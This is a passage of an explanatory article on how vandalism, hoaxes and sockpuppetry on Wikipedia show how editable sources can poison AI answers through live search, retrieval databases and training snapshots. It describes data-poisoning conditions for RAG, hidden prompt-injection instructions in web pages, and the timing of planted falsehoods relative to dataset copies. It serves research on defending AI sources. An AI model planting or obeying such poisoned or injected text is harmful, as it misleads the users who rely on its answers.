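# Wikipedia vandalism and sockpuppetry as evidence about the poisoning of AI sources

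## How Wikipedia text reaches an AI answer

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia, launched in January 2001, that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Its more than 65 million articles, in over 300 languages, get nearly 15 billion views a month, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini look up its articles while answering questions, and developers train the language models behind these chatbots on copies of its text.

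A false sentence on Wikipedia can turn up in an AI answer. People have added false sentences to Wikipedia since its early days. The site keeps old versions of its pages, so researchers can find out how long those sentences lasted and who removed them. Those findings are relevant to a newer problem, in which people plant text for AI systems to pick up. The problem extends to every editable source, meaning any public page that outsiders can change or add to, such as a Reddit thread or a fan wiki.

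### Editing, history and reverts

On most Wikipedia articles, a new version replaces the old one as soon as an editor publishes it, before anybody has checked it. Administrators protect some pages, usually ones that attract trouble, so that only certain accounts can edit them.

Every time someone publishes a change, the software saves a complete new version of the article, called a revision, with the time, the editor's name or another identifier, and often a short note on the reason. The revision history lists these versions back to the first, and any reader can open an old one or compare two. However, administrators can hide a revision, such as one that libels somebody, and when they delete an article, they also remove its history from public view.

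A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page. It adds a new revision with the same text as the earlier one, so when a revert removes false text, that text stays in the page's history. The survival time of false text is the time between the revision that adds it and the revision that removes it. Editors also revert honest mistakes and each other's changes in disputes, so the number of reverts does not equal the number of malicious edits.

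### Three routes from the page to the answer

In an invented example, the Wikipedia article on the lighthouse at Vellin Point correctly says the lighthouse is still in use. At 10:00 on a Monday, someone adds that it closed in 1962 after a fire. At 16:00, a volunteer notices the edit and reverts it.

One route is a live fetch, in which the AI product searches the web when the user asks a question. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. A language model rewrites the question as several search queries, a search engine returns its top-ranked pages for each, and the model writes an answer from summaries of those pages, with links. This is now normal in AI search. In the tests reported in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), ChatGPT ran a search for 98.6% of prompts, Google's AI Overviews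 for 99.7% and Perplexity for all of them.

Someone who asks about the lighthouse at noon may be told that it closed in 1962, but by 17:00 the answer should be correct. The revert repairs this route almost completely, without any action by the AI company. However, search engines keep their own copies of pages and often pass along only a short extract, so a "live" answer can rest on text that is hours or days old.

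A second way in is a stored copy. Here a company builds its own database of documents and has the model answer from passages that it pulls out for each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe how the database works:

- Software cuts each document into passages.
- An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
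- When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers lie closest.
- Another model re-ranks those passages, and the best few go to the language model together with the question.

If the company copied the lighthouse article at noon, a passage in its database now contains the false sentence about the 1962 closure. The volunteer's revert corrects Wikipedia but not the database, which keeps the sentence until the company chooses to refresh its copy. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, offers the same data in three ways: single articles on request, bulk files, and a stream of changes as they happen. Its customers include Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. A company that follows the stream could drop the false sentence within minutes of the revert, while one that loaded a bulk file in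 spring and never replaced it would still be using the sentence in autumn. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, the service also supplies, with each revision, an estimated probability that someone will revert it, so that customers can decide whether to take the newest edit or wait for the next one.

The remaining route is training, in which a developer takes a snapshot (a dated copy of the whole site), mixes it with other text and trains a model on the mixture. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model and leaves no passage that an engineer could look up and correct. If the snapshot dates from Monday noon, the false closure is in the training data of every model that uses that file, and reverting the edit on Wikipedia won't remove it. A new model trained on a later snapshot may be free of it if no other website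 copied the sentence in the meantime. Even when the sentence is in the training data, it may have no noticeable effect on a model's answers, because it is one among billions.

The routes differ in how easily they pick up a short-lived falsehood and how long they keep it. During those six hours, every live question about the lighthouse could bring back the false sentence, but afterwards almost none will. A company that copies Wikipedia once a month, at a random moment, has less than a 1% chance of copying the false sentence, but if it does, it keeps the sentence for a month.

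### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning means placing text in a source so that an AI system that reads it will repeat or learn something the attacker chose. The attacker needs no access to the model. If the system retrieves text to answer questions, the planted passage must meet two conditions described by Mu and colleagues. The system must select the passage for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and the model must then rely on the passage over what it learned in training (the generation condition). Much false text fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

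The definition depends on purpose, which separates poisoning from honest error. A volunteer who misreads 1926 as 1962 has not poisoned anything, although the person asking the chatbot is just as badly misinformed. Cases in between usually involve two people. For example, a prankster might invent the fire on a blog with chatbots in mind, and a well-meaning editor might copy it into the article. The blog post is poisoning, while the Wikipedia edit is an honest error even though it causes most of the harm.

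Bias is a slant in what a source covers or how it words things. It can build up from thousands of sincere edits without anybody planning it. Bias is harder to distinguish from poisoning when one editor adds only accurate but unflattering statements about a politician, hoping that chatbots will repeat them. This fits the definition of poisoning, which doesn't require the text to be false.

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions to the AI system in a page, for example to disregard its other sources. The instructions may be invisible to human readers. Mu and colleagues class this separately from data poisoning, which gets the model to accept a statement as information. A false claim that one website is the only reliable authority on a subject falls somewhere between the two, because it is worded as a fact but has much of the effect of a command.

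### Vandalism, hoaxes, sockpuppets and advocacy

Vandalism is an edit made in bad faith to damage an article. It can be obvious, such as obscenities or a blanked page, or subtle, such as a changed digit in a population figure. Wikipedia's essay *Avoid the word "vandal"* quotes the site's policy that "any good-faith effort to improve the encyclopedia is not vandalism", however misguided. The hard case is an editor who sincerely believes a wrong date and restores it each time others correct it. Wikipedia's page on disruptive editing covers such editors, who harm the encyclopedia without meaning to and are not vandals. Outsiders who study the history see only the edits and have to guess whether the editor was sincere.

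A hoax is a deliberate falsehood written to look true. Wikipedia counts hoaxes as vandalism, and its page on obvious vandalism lists plausible-sounding hoaxes, with a made-up celebrity pregnancy as the example. A hoax differs from cruder vandalism in that its writer wants readers to believe it. A deadpan claim that a lighthouse keeper kept forty peacocks could be either, depending on whether the writer hoped to fool people or just to amuse a friend.

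*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) defines hoax articles as ones "containing fabricated facts about nonexistent entities or events". A hoax fact is a single invention in an otherwise sound article, like the 1962 fire. A long false section about a naval battle in the article on a real village is still a hoax fact, because the village exists, but a separate page about the battle would be a hoax article. The difference matters for detection because new pages and small changes to old ones go through different checks.

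A sockpuppet is one of several accounts that a person runs while hiding that they belong together, usually to make one opinion look like several. Someone who openly declares a second account, for example to use on public computers, is not running a sockpuppet. Two employees of a tour company who each have a single account and support each other in every argument are not sockpuppets either, but they present other editors with much the same problem as sockpuppets do, because the accounts seem to agree independently when they don't.

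In rule-abiding advocacy, people try to make an article favour their side while following Wikipedia's rules. Wikipedia's essay *Most people who disagree with you on content are not vandals* states that pushing a point of view is not vandalism. A press officer who declares her employer and proposes accurate, well-sourced and uniformly flattering sentences on an article's discussion page is an advocate of this kind. If she does it so that chatbots will repeat the sentences, she also meets the definition of poisoning. Unlike a sockpuppet operator, she lets other editors know who she is, so they can discount what she proposes.

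Most of the vandals and hoaxers in Wikipedia's record were not thinking about AI, and many wrote before chatbots could search the web. Their text still takes the same three routes to an AI answer. The record is therefore good evidence about what happens to false text once it is on a page, but weaker evidence about what someone would write for an AI system to read.

### How often AI products cite editable sources

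Several groups have counted the links that AI products attach to their answers. In April 2025, Pew Research Center reran the searches that 900 American adults had made in March and recorded up to three sources from each AI summary that appeared (*Google users are less likely to click on links*). *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots through their ordinary web pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) sent 651 questions about American home internet service to three products every day for 90 days. Two vendors that track brands in AI answers have also published figures, Similarweb in *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* and Limy in *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* (2026).

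| Who measured | What they measured | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 12,593 Google AI summaries, spring 2025 | Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together 15% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 2,848 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Wikipedia about 3.6% |
| Similarweb | ChatGPT, US, January–February 2026 | Wikipedia 13.2%, Reddit 12.0% |
| Similarweb | Google AI Mode, same months | Fandom (fan wikis) 7.2%, Wikipedia 5.2%, Reddit 4.2% |
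| Chen and Koudas | Gemini, June–September 2026 | Reddit 13% |
| Limy | Five AI products, 977 company accounts, May 2025–August 2026 | Wikipedia 0.39% |

Allaham and Diakopoulos report that the 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations and that Wikipedia, the most cited of all, received 15.2% of that portion, or about 3.6% of all citations. Answers with links had about nine each, so there was roughly one Wikipedia link for every three of these answers. A much higher figure in circulation, 47.9% for ChatGPT, is Wikipedia's share of only the citations that went to ChatGPT's ten most cited sources, according to Search Engine Journal.

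The two vendors' figures differ by a factor of about thirty, and the dates do not explain the gap. In January and February 2026, the months that Similarweb covers, Limy has Wikipedia at 1.11% and 0.65% across its five products. The choice of questions probably explains more. Well over half of Limy's citations come from commercial prompts, for which an encyclopedia is seldom the natural source. Similarweb does not describe its prompts, and it reports a total of nearly 600,000 citations for both products, although its ChatGPT table alone implies about 900,000. There also seems to have been a real decline, as Wikipedia's share for OpenAI in Limy's data fell from 5.32% in the first month to 0.29% in the last. For general-knowledge questions, the Northwestern figure of 3.6% is the most dependable of these, because Allaham and Diakopoulos say what they asked and recorded what ordinary users would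 see.

The number of citations also depends on how the system is queried. When Chen and Koudas queried Perplexity through its API, 96% of its answers had no citations, but in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* it averaged 16 citations per answer.

Mochizuki and colleagues examined how hard it would be for an outsider to publish on the sites that AI products cite, which is closer to what a defender would ask. They wrote 20 questions about policy and ideology and applied them to nine Japanese and five American political parties, producing 280 questions. In September 2025, they put each question five times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search on, and collected 4,200 answers. They sorted the cited websites by publisher. "Low-barrier" sources are those where users or owners can freely publish or edit, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs.

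The share of citations from low-barrier sources ranged from 7.2% for OpenAI's model on Japanese parties to 30.9% for Gemini on American ones. The paper's summary gives a figure of approximately 30%, which matches Gemini's American answers but not OpenAI's. In OpenAI's American answers, 92.1% of citations were to the parties' own sites, news and industry sites, and academic and government sites, so at most 7.9% were to low-barrier sources. The share was higher for obscure subjects, at around 40% in Gemini's and Claude's answers about the small Libertarian and Constitution parties.

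The low-barrier category includes more than editable pages, since an attacker can start a blog but cannot rewrite someone else's. The sorting was also imprecise about Reddit, which the text counts as low-barrier but the classification prompt in the appendix gives as an example of mass media, which ranks as medium. Cited pages did not always have much influence on the answer. When the researchers compared each answer's sentences with those of the cited pages, low-barrier pages tended to match less closely than official ones.

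Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, also rely on user-generated pages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations in its tests went to user-generated content.

All these counts miss some of the Wikipedia text that reaches an answer. A product may read a page without linking to it, and a linked news story may have taken a fact from Wikipedia. Citations also don't show what a model learned in training. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of the brand mentions in ChatGPT's answers had no supporting page, even with web search on.

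## How long false text stays on Wikipedia

In the lighthouse example, a volunteer removed the false sentence after six hours. Real survival times run from a few seconds to many years. Editors remove most crude vandalism within minutes, but a plausible false sentence in a sound article tends to last longer. Judging by a handful of small experiments, it has a slightly better than even chance of lasting two days, and one that lasts two days may well stay for months. The evidence on crude vandalism is much stronger than the evidence on plausible falsehoods, because it is hard to measure how long a falsehood lasts if nobody has noticed it.

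### The survival function

Researchers describe how long false text lasts with a survival function, S(t), which is the share of false texts still on the page at time t after they appeared. It starts at 1 and never rises. The median survival time is the time when S(t) reaches one half. The mean is the area under the curve, so a few texts that stay for years can add more to it than hundreds that vanish in the first hour.

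For *Study of vandalism survival times*, Cobb (2009) took 100 random articles from English Wikipedia and read back through each history to the most recent clear case of vandalism. Seventy-five of the articles had never been vandalized. Editors had corrected the damage in 23 of the other 25. Five corrections came in less than a minute and another 11 within 19 minutes. Four took between 1 and 12 hours, and the last three took about 41 hours, 10 days and 106 days. In the two remaining articles, the vandalism was still there when Cobb looked, and in one of them it dated from February 2007, more than two years earlier.

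The median of the 23 corrected cases is the twelfth value, 4 minutes. If the two uncorrected cases go at the end of the list, the median of all 25 is the thirteenth value, 5 minutes. The median hardly changes because it is the same whether the slowest cases took a week or a decade.

Adding or removing one article can change the mean time that false text stayed up from hours to weeks. For the 23 corrected cases, the mean is about 7,440 minutes, or a little over five days. The slowest case lasted 106 days, which is 89% of the combined time for all 23. Without it, the mean falls to less than 14 hours. Adding the February 2007 case to the full 23, counted up to when Cobb found it, raises the mean to about 40 days.

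Of all 25 cases, 36% lasted more than an hour, 20% more than a day and 12% more than a month. (These shares assume that the second uncorrected case, which Cobb does not date, was also more than a month old.)

Of the corrected cases, seven lasted more than an hour, four more than 10 hours, two more than 100 hours and one more than 1,000 hours. The number roughly halves with each tenfold increase in time. This is the pattern of a power law, or Pareto distribution, in which S(t), the share of cases lasting longer than t, is proportional to t^(−α). Here α is about 0.3, within Cobb's estimated range of 0.25 to 0.40.

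When α is below 1, the mean of a Pareto distribution is infinite. In the counts above, each tenfold increase in duration halves the number of cases, but those cases last about ten times as long. Each step therefore adds about five times as much total time as the one before, and the total grows without limit. A mean calculated from real data is always finite because no edit can outlast Wikipedia, but its size depends mostly on how far back the researcher looked.

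Cobb dismisses the mean as meaningless for this reason, and it doesn't describe a typical case. But the total time false text stays on the page matters to anyone who copies the site, because a copy made at a random moment is far more likely to include text that stays for 106 days than text that stays for 4 minutes.

Analysts can also get a steadier average by leaving out the slow cases, but that is worse than using either figure. Wikimedia's developers discussed revert times in the Wikidata database on a Wikimedia Phabricator task page, *Run analysis of revert time and number changes over time for wikidata*. The first analysis recorded there dropped every revert slower than 48 hours. The same cut would lower Cobb's mean from five days to about three hours. The analysts then switched to medians, quartiles and geometric means, which a few extreme values affect much less.

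Cobb's sample of 25 cases is too small for precise shares, since a measured 20% is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 7% and 41%. Cobb's unpublished studies from one and two years earlier had found medians of five and six minutes. Cobb took the drop to four as a sign of improvement, but samples of this size can't establish that. The make-up of the sample is a bigger limitation for the question of poisoning. Cobb estimated that 84% of the vandalism was adolescent fooling around. Only two cases, about 8%, seemed to come from people trying to leave a permanent and nearly invisible mark, for example by slightly misspelling an obscure name.

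### Crude vandalism and ordinary reverts

Larger studies have found that editors usually remove obvious damage quickly. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004), in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, searched Wikipedia's history up to May 2003 for mass deletions, which they defined as versions at least 90% smaller than the page had been at its largest. They excluded redirects and versions by administrators. The 3,574 mass deletions lasted a median of 2.8 minutes and a mean of 7.7 days. Some of these edits looked well-meant, so the researchers also picked out 47 in which the remaining text contained a particular obscenity. Those lasted a median of 1.7 minutes and a mean of 1.8 days.

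An emptied page is among the easiest kinds of damage to spot, and it contains no false statement for a chatbot to repeat. The result is best read as an upper limit on how fast Wikipedia's volunteers reacted in those years.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used more recent and much more extensive data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which covers all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reverts by phrases that editors often use in edit comments, and assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it. About half of the reverts came within 5 minutes, but 32% took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day.

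Cobb's 23 corrected cases, from twelve years earlier, give nearly the same figures: 57% within 5 minutes, 87% within a day and 30% over an hour. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the two studies timed different things. The later study covers all kinds of reverts, not only the removal of vandalism. It misses cases where an editor deleted a false sentence without using one of the listed phrases, and its times are too short when the false text came from an edit further back.

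Carlini and colleagues also state that English Wikipedia takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, which does not fit their own distribution of revert times. If 10% of reverts take more than a day, they add at least 2.4 hours to the mean, and the 22% that take between an hour and a day add at least 0.2, for a minimum of 2.6 hours. The mean is probably far higher because the distribution has a long tail.

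How long bad text stays on a page seems to depend more on how easily an editor can recognise the problem than on the year. AcaWiki's *What Wikipedia deletes*, which summarises research on the revisions that administrators hid in 2010, reports that harmful text stayed in the current version of a page for a median of 2 minutes across all incidents and 21 days for breaches of copyright. Copied text usually reads like a normal encyclopedia article, so an editor has to know or find the original to see what is wrong with it. Well-written false text poses much the same difficulty.

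### Hoax articles

Kumar and colleagues collected 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and later deleted. To see how long hoaxes lasted after getting past the first check, they measured the time from when a volunteer patrolled the new article, or checked it as part of a systematic review of new pages, to when somebody flagged it as a hoax.

Readers could see the hoaxes for somewhat longer than the time between patrol and flagging, because the articles were also visible before patrol and until deletion. Volunteers patrolled 80% of all new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. After hoaxes were flagged, editors discussed them and deleted 88% within a day and 99% within a month.

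Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

A hoax that survived its first day was much more likely to last. If a text has lasted for time t, its chance of lasting a further time d is S(t + d) / S(t), where S(t) is the share of texts that survive to time t. Since 8% of hoaxes survived a day and 4% survived a month, a hoax that had survived a day had a 50% chance of lasting another month. Its chance of lasting another year was 18%, compared with about 1% for a hoax that had just been through patrol.

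The removal of hoaxes slows suddenly after the first hour, for two likely reasons. Editors catch clumsy hoaxes first, so those that remain after a day are better made. Attention also drops, because only new articles get a routine check. Both probably contribute, though the suddenness of the slowdown points to attention. If only quality mattered, removals would probably decline more gradually, as editors found the mediocre hoaxes over the following days. The article "Bicholim conflict", about an invented war, passed far more than the routine check. Editors gave it "good article" status, which it kept for about five years until somebody exposed it in 2012.

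These figures do not apply to a single false sentence in a real article. Kumar and colleagues excluded hoax facts in mostly correct articles because Wikipedia has no tag for them, so there was no list to collect. A sentence added to an old article also does not go through the check that caught nine in ten hoaxes.

### Falsehoods that nobody found

The main objection to most of these figures is that they cover only falsehoods that somebody detected. They leave out hoaxes that nobody has flagged, which are missing from the 21,218, and false dates that nobody has reverted.

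The size of the resulting error depends on how many falsehoods remain undetected. If u is the undetected share of all false texts, the true survival function is u + (1 − u) × S(t), where S(t) is the survival function for detected ones. If another 10 hoaxes are still on the site for every 100 that editors found, the share that lasts more than a day rises from 8% to 16% (18 in 110). With 50 undetected hoaxes for every 100 found, it would be 39%. Nobody knows the real number, but it was above zero in 2016, when Kumar and colleagues ran a hoax-detecting program over Wikipedia's revision history and found hoaxes that editors had missed.

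The objection applies less to Cobb's study, because Cobb personally read the edit histories and found two cases that no editor had corrected. But someone looking for clear vandalism will miss a wrong date that looks plausible.

It is better to get a list of errors from outside Wikipedia. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, using scientific papers that journals had retracted, or withdrawn, because of error, misconduct or another serious problem. The Retraction Watch database lists these papers, so the researchers could find Wikipedia citations to them whether or not any editor had noticed the retraction. They found 1,181 citations on 900 pages. Of these citations, 845 were problematic: editors had added 608 before the retraction and 237 after it without telling readers that the paper was retracted.

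For each citation, the researchers measured the time from the first day the paper was both cited and retracted to the day an editor removed the citation or put a warning in the article's text. They excluded 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction, which left 762. By October 2024, editors had corrected 484 of these, and 278 were still uncorrected.

Shi and colleagues included the 278 unresolved cases by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics. It counts each one as uncorrected for as long as the researchers could observe it. Leaving these cases out would have repeated the mistake of counting only what editors found. The estimated median was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years, and 67% of the citations were still uncorrected after 1,000 days. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences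 and 2,720 in the life sciences.

This is several hundred thousand times the median for vandalism, partly because the definition of a correction is strict. It excludes notices in the reference list, which a program called RetractionBot had added to 59% of the citations at some point. A reader who checked the references would often have seen a warning long before the official correction. A statement that cites a retracted paper is also not always false. Only about half of the retractions were for fraud, error or unreliable results, and the others were for reasons such as plagiarism or authorship disputes.

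Even so, a large difference would remain, because volunteers who watch for vandalism look at new edits. Most of these citations were good when somebody added them and became bad when a journal made an announcement elsewhere, so there was no suspicious edit to notice. An editor could find the problem only by checking old text against outside sources. The same is true of a planted falsehood that the first reviewers missed. Editors were also slower to correct citations to papers that other scientists had cited often, which suggests that false text lasts longer when its source looks respectable.

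In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) studied the pages of US politicians during the 2024 election campaign. They manually classified more than 1,700 edits and also used a revert-risk model, which estimates how likely an edit is to be reverted. Editors responded quickly to high-risk edits, but problematic edits with lower scores could stay for long periods. Outright misinformation made up only about 1% of the classified edits, and most of the cases they identified involved biased wording rather than wrong facts. That is around 17 edits, too few to show much about how long false facts last on such pages. The findings do suggest that problematic text can get through on some of Wikipedia's most closely watched pages if it doesn't look like vandalism.

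An audit of Wikipedia's current text can show that undetected errors exist, but not how old they are. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, describes research that used a program called CLAIRE and human annotators to check random facts from English Wikipedia for contradictions. At least 3.3% of the facts contradicted another fact on Wikipedia. The researchers mention outdated information, ignorance of related articles and simple slips as possible causes, so most of these errors could be accidental. The method also misses any falsehood that no other article contradicts. It would catch the false claim that the lighthouse closed in 1962 only if another page mentioned that the lighthouse was still in use.

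### Planted falsehoods

Planting false statements answers the objection most directly, because the experimenter knows about every one of them. The first attempts followed an August 2004 newspaper article that dismissed Wikipedia as a source. Alexander Halavais, a professor of communications, made 13 changes, ranging from obvious to subtle, on 13 pages. Editors fixed all of them within hours, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia proves its amazing self-healing powers* (2004). Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) puts the time at under three hours and gives two of the subtler examples: that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years, and that a Disney film had won an Oscar for editing.

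Another person took up the same challenge and got the opposite result. In *Wikipedia != Authoritative?*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, Frozen North reported inserting five errors over five days. All five stayed until Frozen North removed them.

Halavais used a single pseudonym, so anyone who became suspicious of one change could open the list of that account's other edits and undo them all. The 13 removals may therefore have come from only one or two discoveries, which would make the two results less contradictory than they look.

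The philosopher P.D. Magnus designed a larger test to reduce this problem. In November and December 2007, he inserted 36 small invented claims, which he called fibs, into articles about well-known and less well-known philosophers and tracked them for 48 hours. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) presents the analysis, and his *Fibs in Wikipedia* lists every fib and its outcome. Editors removed 15 of the fibs and marked 3 as doubtful or needing a source. The other 18 were untouched after 48 hours.

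| Study | What it followed | Still there after an hour | After a day | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Hoax articles that editors later found, timed from patrol | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | Edits that editors later reverted | 32% | 10% | – |
| Cobb | Vandalism in random articles | 36% | 20% | 12% |
| Magnus | Planted fibs, including those marked as doubtful | 83% | 58% | – |

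*48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson 2008), a summary of the experiment, gives a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent articles. That median covers only the fibs that somebody caught. Since 21 of the 36 were still in place after two days, the median time to removal for all 36 was more than 48 hours. A researcher using only the site's records would have found the 15 removals and concluded that editors remove such edits in about two hours.

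Even the 15 removals overstate how often an editor independently recognised a fib. Twice, one editor removed three fibs in a row, presumably after tracing them from one article to the next. Counting each set of three as one find leaves 11 out of 32, or about a third. One of the 11 was an extra fib about John Stuart Mill that Magnus planted to test an editor who had already removed an earlier one.

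Chance also played a part. The fib that David Hume used to wrestle with local sportsmen counts as not fixed. About 52 hours after Magnus inserted it, an anonymous vandal filled part of the article with sexual nonsense. The vandalism drew an editor, who undid it at once and two minutes later marked the wrestling claim as needing a citation.

Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment fifteen years later and reported "surprisingly similar results" in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, although Wikipedia and its community of editors had changed. The similarity is the best reason to think the older figures still apply.

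*Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015) describes a longer experiment in which Gregory Kohs inserted misinformation into 30 articles. In 63% of cases it lasted for weeks or months, which is close to the 58% of Magnus's fibs that were still there after two days. The comparison is loose because the two experimenters wrote different falsehoods for different articles, but the similar rates fit the pattern in the hoax data that editors mostly catch falsehoods early, if they catch them at all.

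These experiments partly answer the objection. They show that the survival times of detected vandalism are a very poor guide to how long plausible falsehoods last, but they don't give a reliable survival curve. The largest used 36 fibs, all on one subject, and most were observed for only 48 hours. The experimenters also chose their own falsehoods, and their choices may have depended on whether they wanted to expose Wikipedia or defend it. Better data may never come, because researchers now hesitate to damage a public encyclopedia to study it. Carlini and colleagues considered planting false edits to be the most accurate method but rejected it as unethical.

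The experimenters mostly did not restore false statements that editors had removed, but someone with a purpose can. When the film composer Maurice Jarre died in 2009, a student named Shane Fitzgerald added an invented quotation to his Wikipedia article to see whether journalists would use it. Slashdot reported that editors removed the unsourced quotation within minutes, but Fitzgerald restored it several times until it stayed up for more than 24 hours. In a table of revert times, this would appear as a few quick removals and one slow one, with a median of minutes.

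## How often readers and machines meet false text

The chance of finding false text in a Wikipedia article depends on how often people add it, how long it stays and which articles the reader opens. Even if editors remove most false passages within minutes, a chatbot may still have a real risk of reading one. Machines and people open different articles, and machines often keep copies of what they read.

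### Why the slowest cases matter most

Suppose people add λ false passages a day to some group of articles, and each stays for T days on average. Over a long period of D days, λ × D passages appear, and together they spend λ × D × T days on the page. Dividing by D gives the average number that are live at any one moment:

N = λ × T

This is Little's law, a standard result about queues. It holds for any distribution of survival times, as long as the two averages stay steady. T must be the mean survival time, not the median, because a passage can mislead readers for as long as it stays up.

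The 23 corrected cases in Cobb's sample lasted 171,115 minutes in total, a mean of 5.17 days each. If people added 23 new cases to a group of articles every day, one of each of these lengths, about 119 cases would be live at a random moment.

| Time to correction | Cases added per day | Share of total time | Live at a random moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | 16 | 0.03% | 0.04 |
| 73 minutes to 41 hours | 5 | 2.3% | 2.7 |
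| 10 days | 1 | 8.3% | 9.8 |
| 106 days | 1 | 89.4% | 106 |

The two slowest cases account for 98% of the total time that cases were live. If patrollers fixed the 16 fastest cases instantly, about 119 cases would still be live. If somebody found the slowest case in 53 days instead of 106, about 66 cases would be live.

Nearly all the vandalism a machine reads at a random time is therefore old, even though editors fix most vandalism within minutes. The cases it reads last about 96 days on average (the sum of the squared durations divided by the sum of the durations).

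Uncorrected cases would probably make the imbalance worse. The vandalism from February 2007 had lasted 839 days when Cobb found it, about seven times as long as all 23 corrected cases combined.

Two of the 100 random articles in Cobb's sample contained uncorrected vandalism on 11 June 2009, so a program that opened articles at random that day would have opened a vandalized one about 2% of the time. With only two cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

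### What people see when they open a page

People mostly open popular articles. A false passage matters to these readers in proportion to how many times the page is viewed before an editor fixes it. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, estimated the number of such views on English Wikipedia from September 2002 to October 2006. They counted a version of an article as damaged if an editor later restored an exact earlier version and either described the edit as repairing vandalism or used an anti-vandalism tool. The old traffic logs no longer existed, so they estimated each article's past views from a month of 2007 logs, adjusting for changes in Wikipedia's total traffic and number of articles.

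Of an estimated 51 billion views, 188 million (0.37%) were of damaged pages. In October 2006, the last month of the study, the share was 0.67%, or about one view in 150. Incidents averaged about 90 views each, but the views were distributed as unevenly as survival times. Editors repaired 42% of the 2.1 million incidents within one estimated view, while 11% lasted for more than 100 views and 1,260 incidents lasted for more than 10,000.

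Priedhorsky and colleagues checked their method against three human judges. It found 62% of the damaged versions, and 77% of the versions it flagged were damaged. The true number of damaged versions would be about a quarter higher than the count (0.77 / 0.62 = 1.24), which would raise the October 2006 figure to about 0.8% if the missed versions were viewed about as often as the flagged ones. The count still leaves out damage that nobody had repaired by the end of the study.

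Most of this damage would not mislead a chatbot's users. The judges found nonsense in 53% of 308 incidents and misinformation, such as changed dates, in 20%. If misinformation made up the same share of damaged views as it did of incidents, readers in October 2006 met it about once in 750 views. The true rate was probably higher, because a wrong date takes longer to notice than gibberish. Even people looking for misinformation had trouble identifying it. At least one of the three judges saw it in 126 incidents, but all three agreed on only 28 of them.

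How often readers see damaged text depends on both how often an article is damaged and how long the damage lasts. In early 2006, someone deleted the whole text of the article "Message", which was a top Google result but was edited only about once every 19 days. It stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. In October 2006, editors repaired most of the damage to the article "Wiki" within minutes or hours, but new damage came so often that more than 10% of the month's 3.1 million views were of a damaged page.

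Hoax articles usually have few readers. Kumar and colleagues looked at the traffic to 1,175 hoaxes that had lasted at least a week after patrol. The median hoax had 3 views a day, and only 1% had 100 or more. Small daily numbers can still add up when a hoax stays online for a long time, and 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each.

Thousands of people can evidently read a well-made hoax without any of them reporting it. Kumar and colleagues found that hoaxes that lasted longer received more views in total. If every reader had the same small chance of exposing a hoax, hoaxes would receive about the same number of views whether they lasted a week or a year. Hoaxes with more daily traffic tended to be discovered sooner, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.23).

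False text may also tend to arrive when interest in a subject is high. In *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023) studied 83 hoaxes from a public list. They measured traffic to the articles each hoax linked to, comparing the week before the hoax was created with the week after, and did the same for genuine articles created that day. For 75 of the 83 hoaxes, traffic was more concentrated in the week before creation than it was for the genuine articles.

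This fits the idea that hoaxers follow public attention, though a hoax would also score high if interest in its subject faded soon after the hoax appeared. The list covers only hoaxes that lasted more than a month after patrol or attracted media coverage, so it may not represent ordinary ones. Priedhorsky and colleagues assume each article's relative popularity stays fairly stable, so their estimates miss short peaks and are somewhat low if other kinds of false text also follow public attention.

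### Machines read the unpopular pages too

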